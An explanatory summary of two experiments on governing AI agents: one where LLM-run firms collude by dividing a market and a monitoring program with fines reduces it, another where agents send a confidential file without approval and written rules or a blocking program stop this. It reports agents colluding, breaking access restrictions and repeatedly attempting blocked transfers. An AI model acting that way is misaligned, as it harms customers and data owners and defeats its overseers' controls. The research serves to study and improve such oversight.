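Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether outside rules can stop sellers from colluding. Two AI agents each ran a firm, and both firms made the same two products. Earlier research had found that such agents tend to divide the market, with each firm taking one product. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs.

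Some pairs played without restrictions, and some had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. A third group played under a governance graph, with a program that checked public market data for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe division).

The average collusion score was 3.1 without restrictions and 1.8 with enforcement, across 90 runs of each. Severe market division fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written ban made no reliable difference. Enforcement clearly helped, but 1.8 is still close to what the researchers call moderate collusion. The enforced version also sent agents regular notices about their status, so the fines may not explain all of the improvement. The score also doesn't measure what customers paid, only how the firms divided the market.

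Written rules did much better in Abdullah X's main experiment. An agent could earn the most by sending a confidential file to a specialist at another organisation, which it was not allowed to do without approval. With no rule in the prompt, agents broke this restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to zero. A program that blocked forbidden transfers also reduced it to zero, though agents still tried to break the restriction in 51 runs. In 44 of those, the agent went on to finish the job properly.

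The two experiments used different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. The detailed rule specified the forbidden action and the alternatives, and an agent that asked for approval earned 9 points instead of 10. A ban on collusion is harder to apply because no single production decision is clearly collusive. Obeying it can also cost a firm profit in every round.

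Neither method produced a violation in 384 runs, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%. If a million agents each did one such job, that rate could mean almost 10,000 violations.
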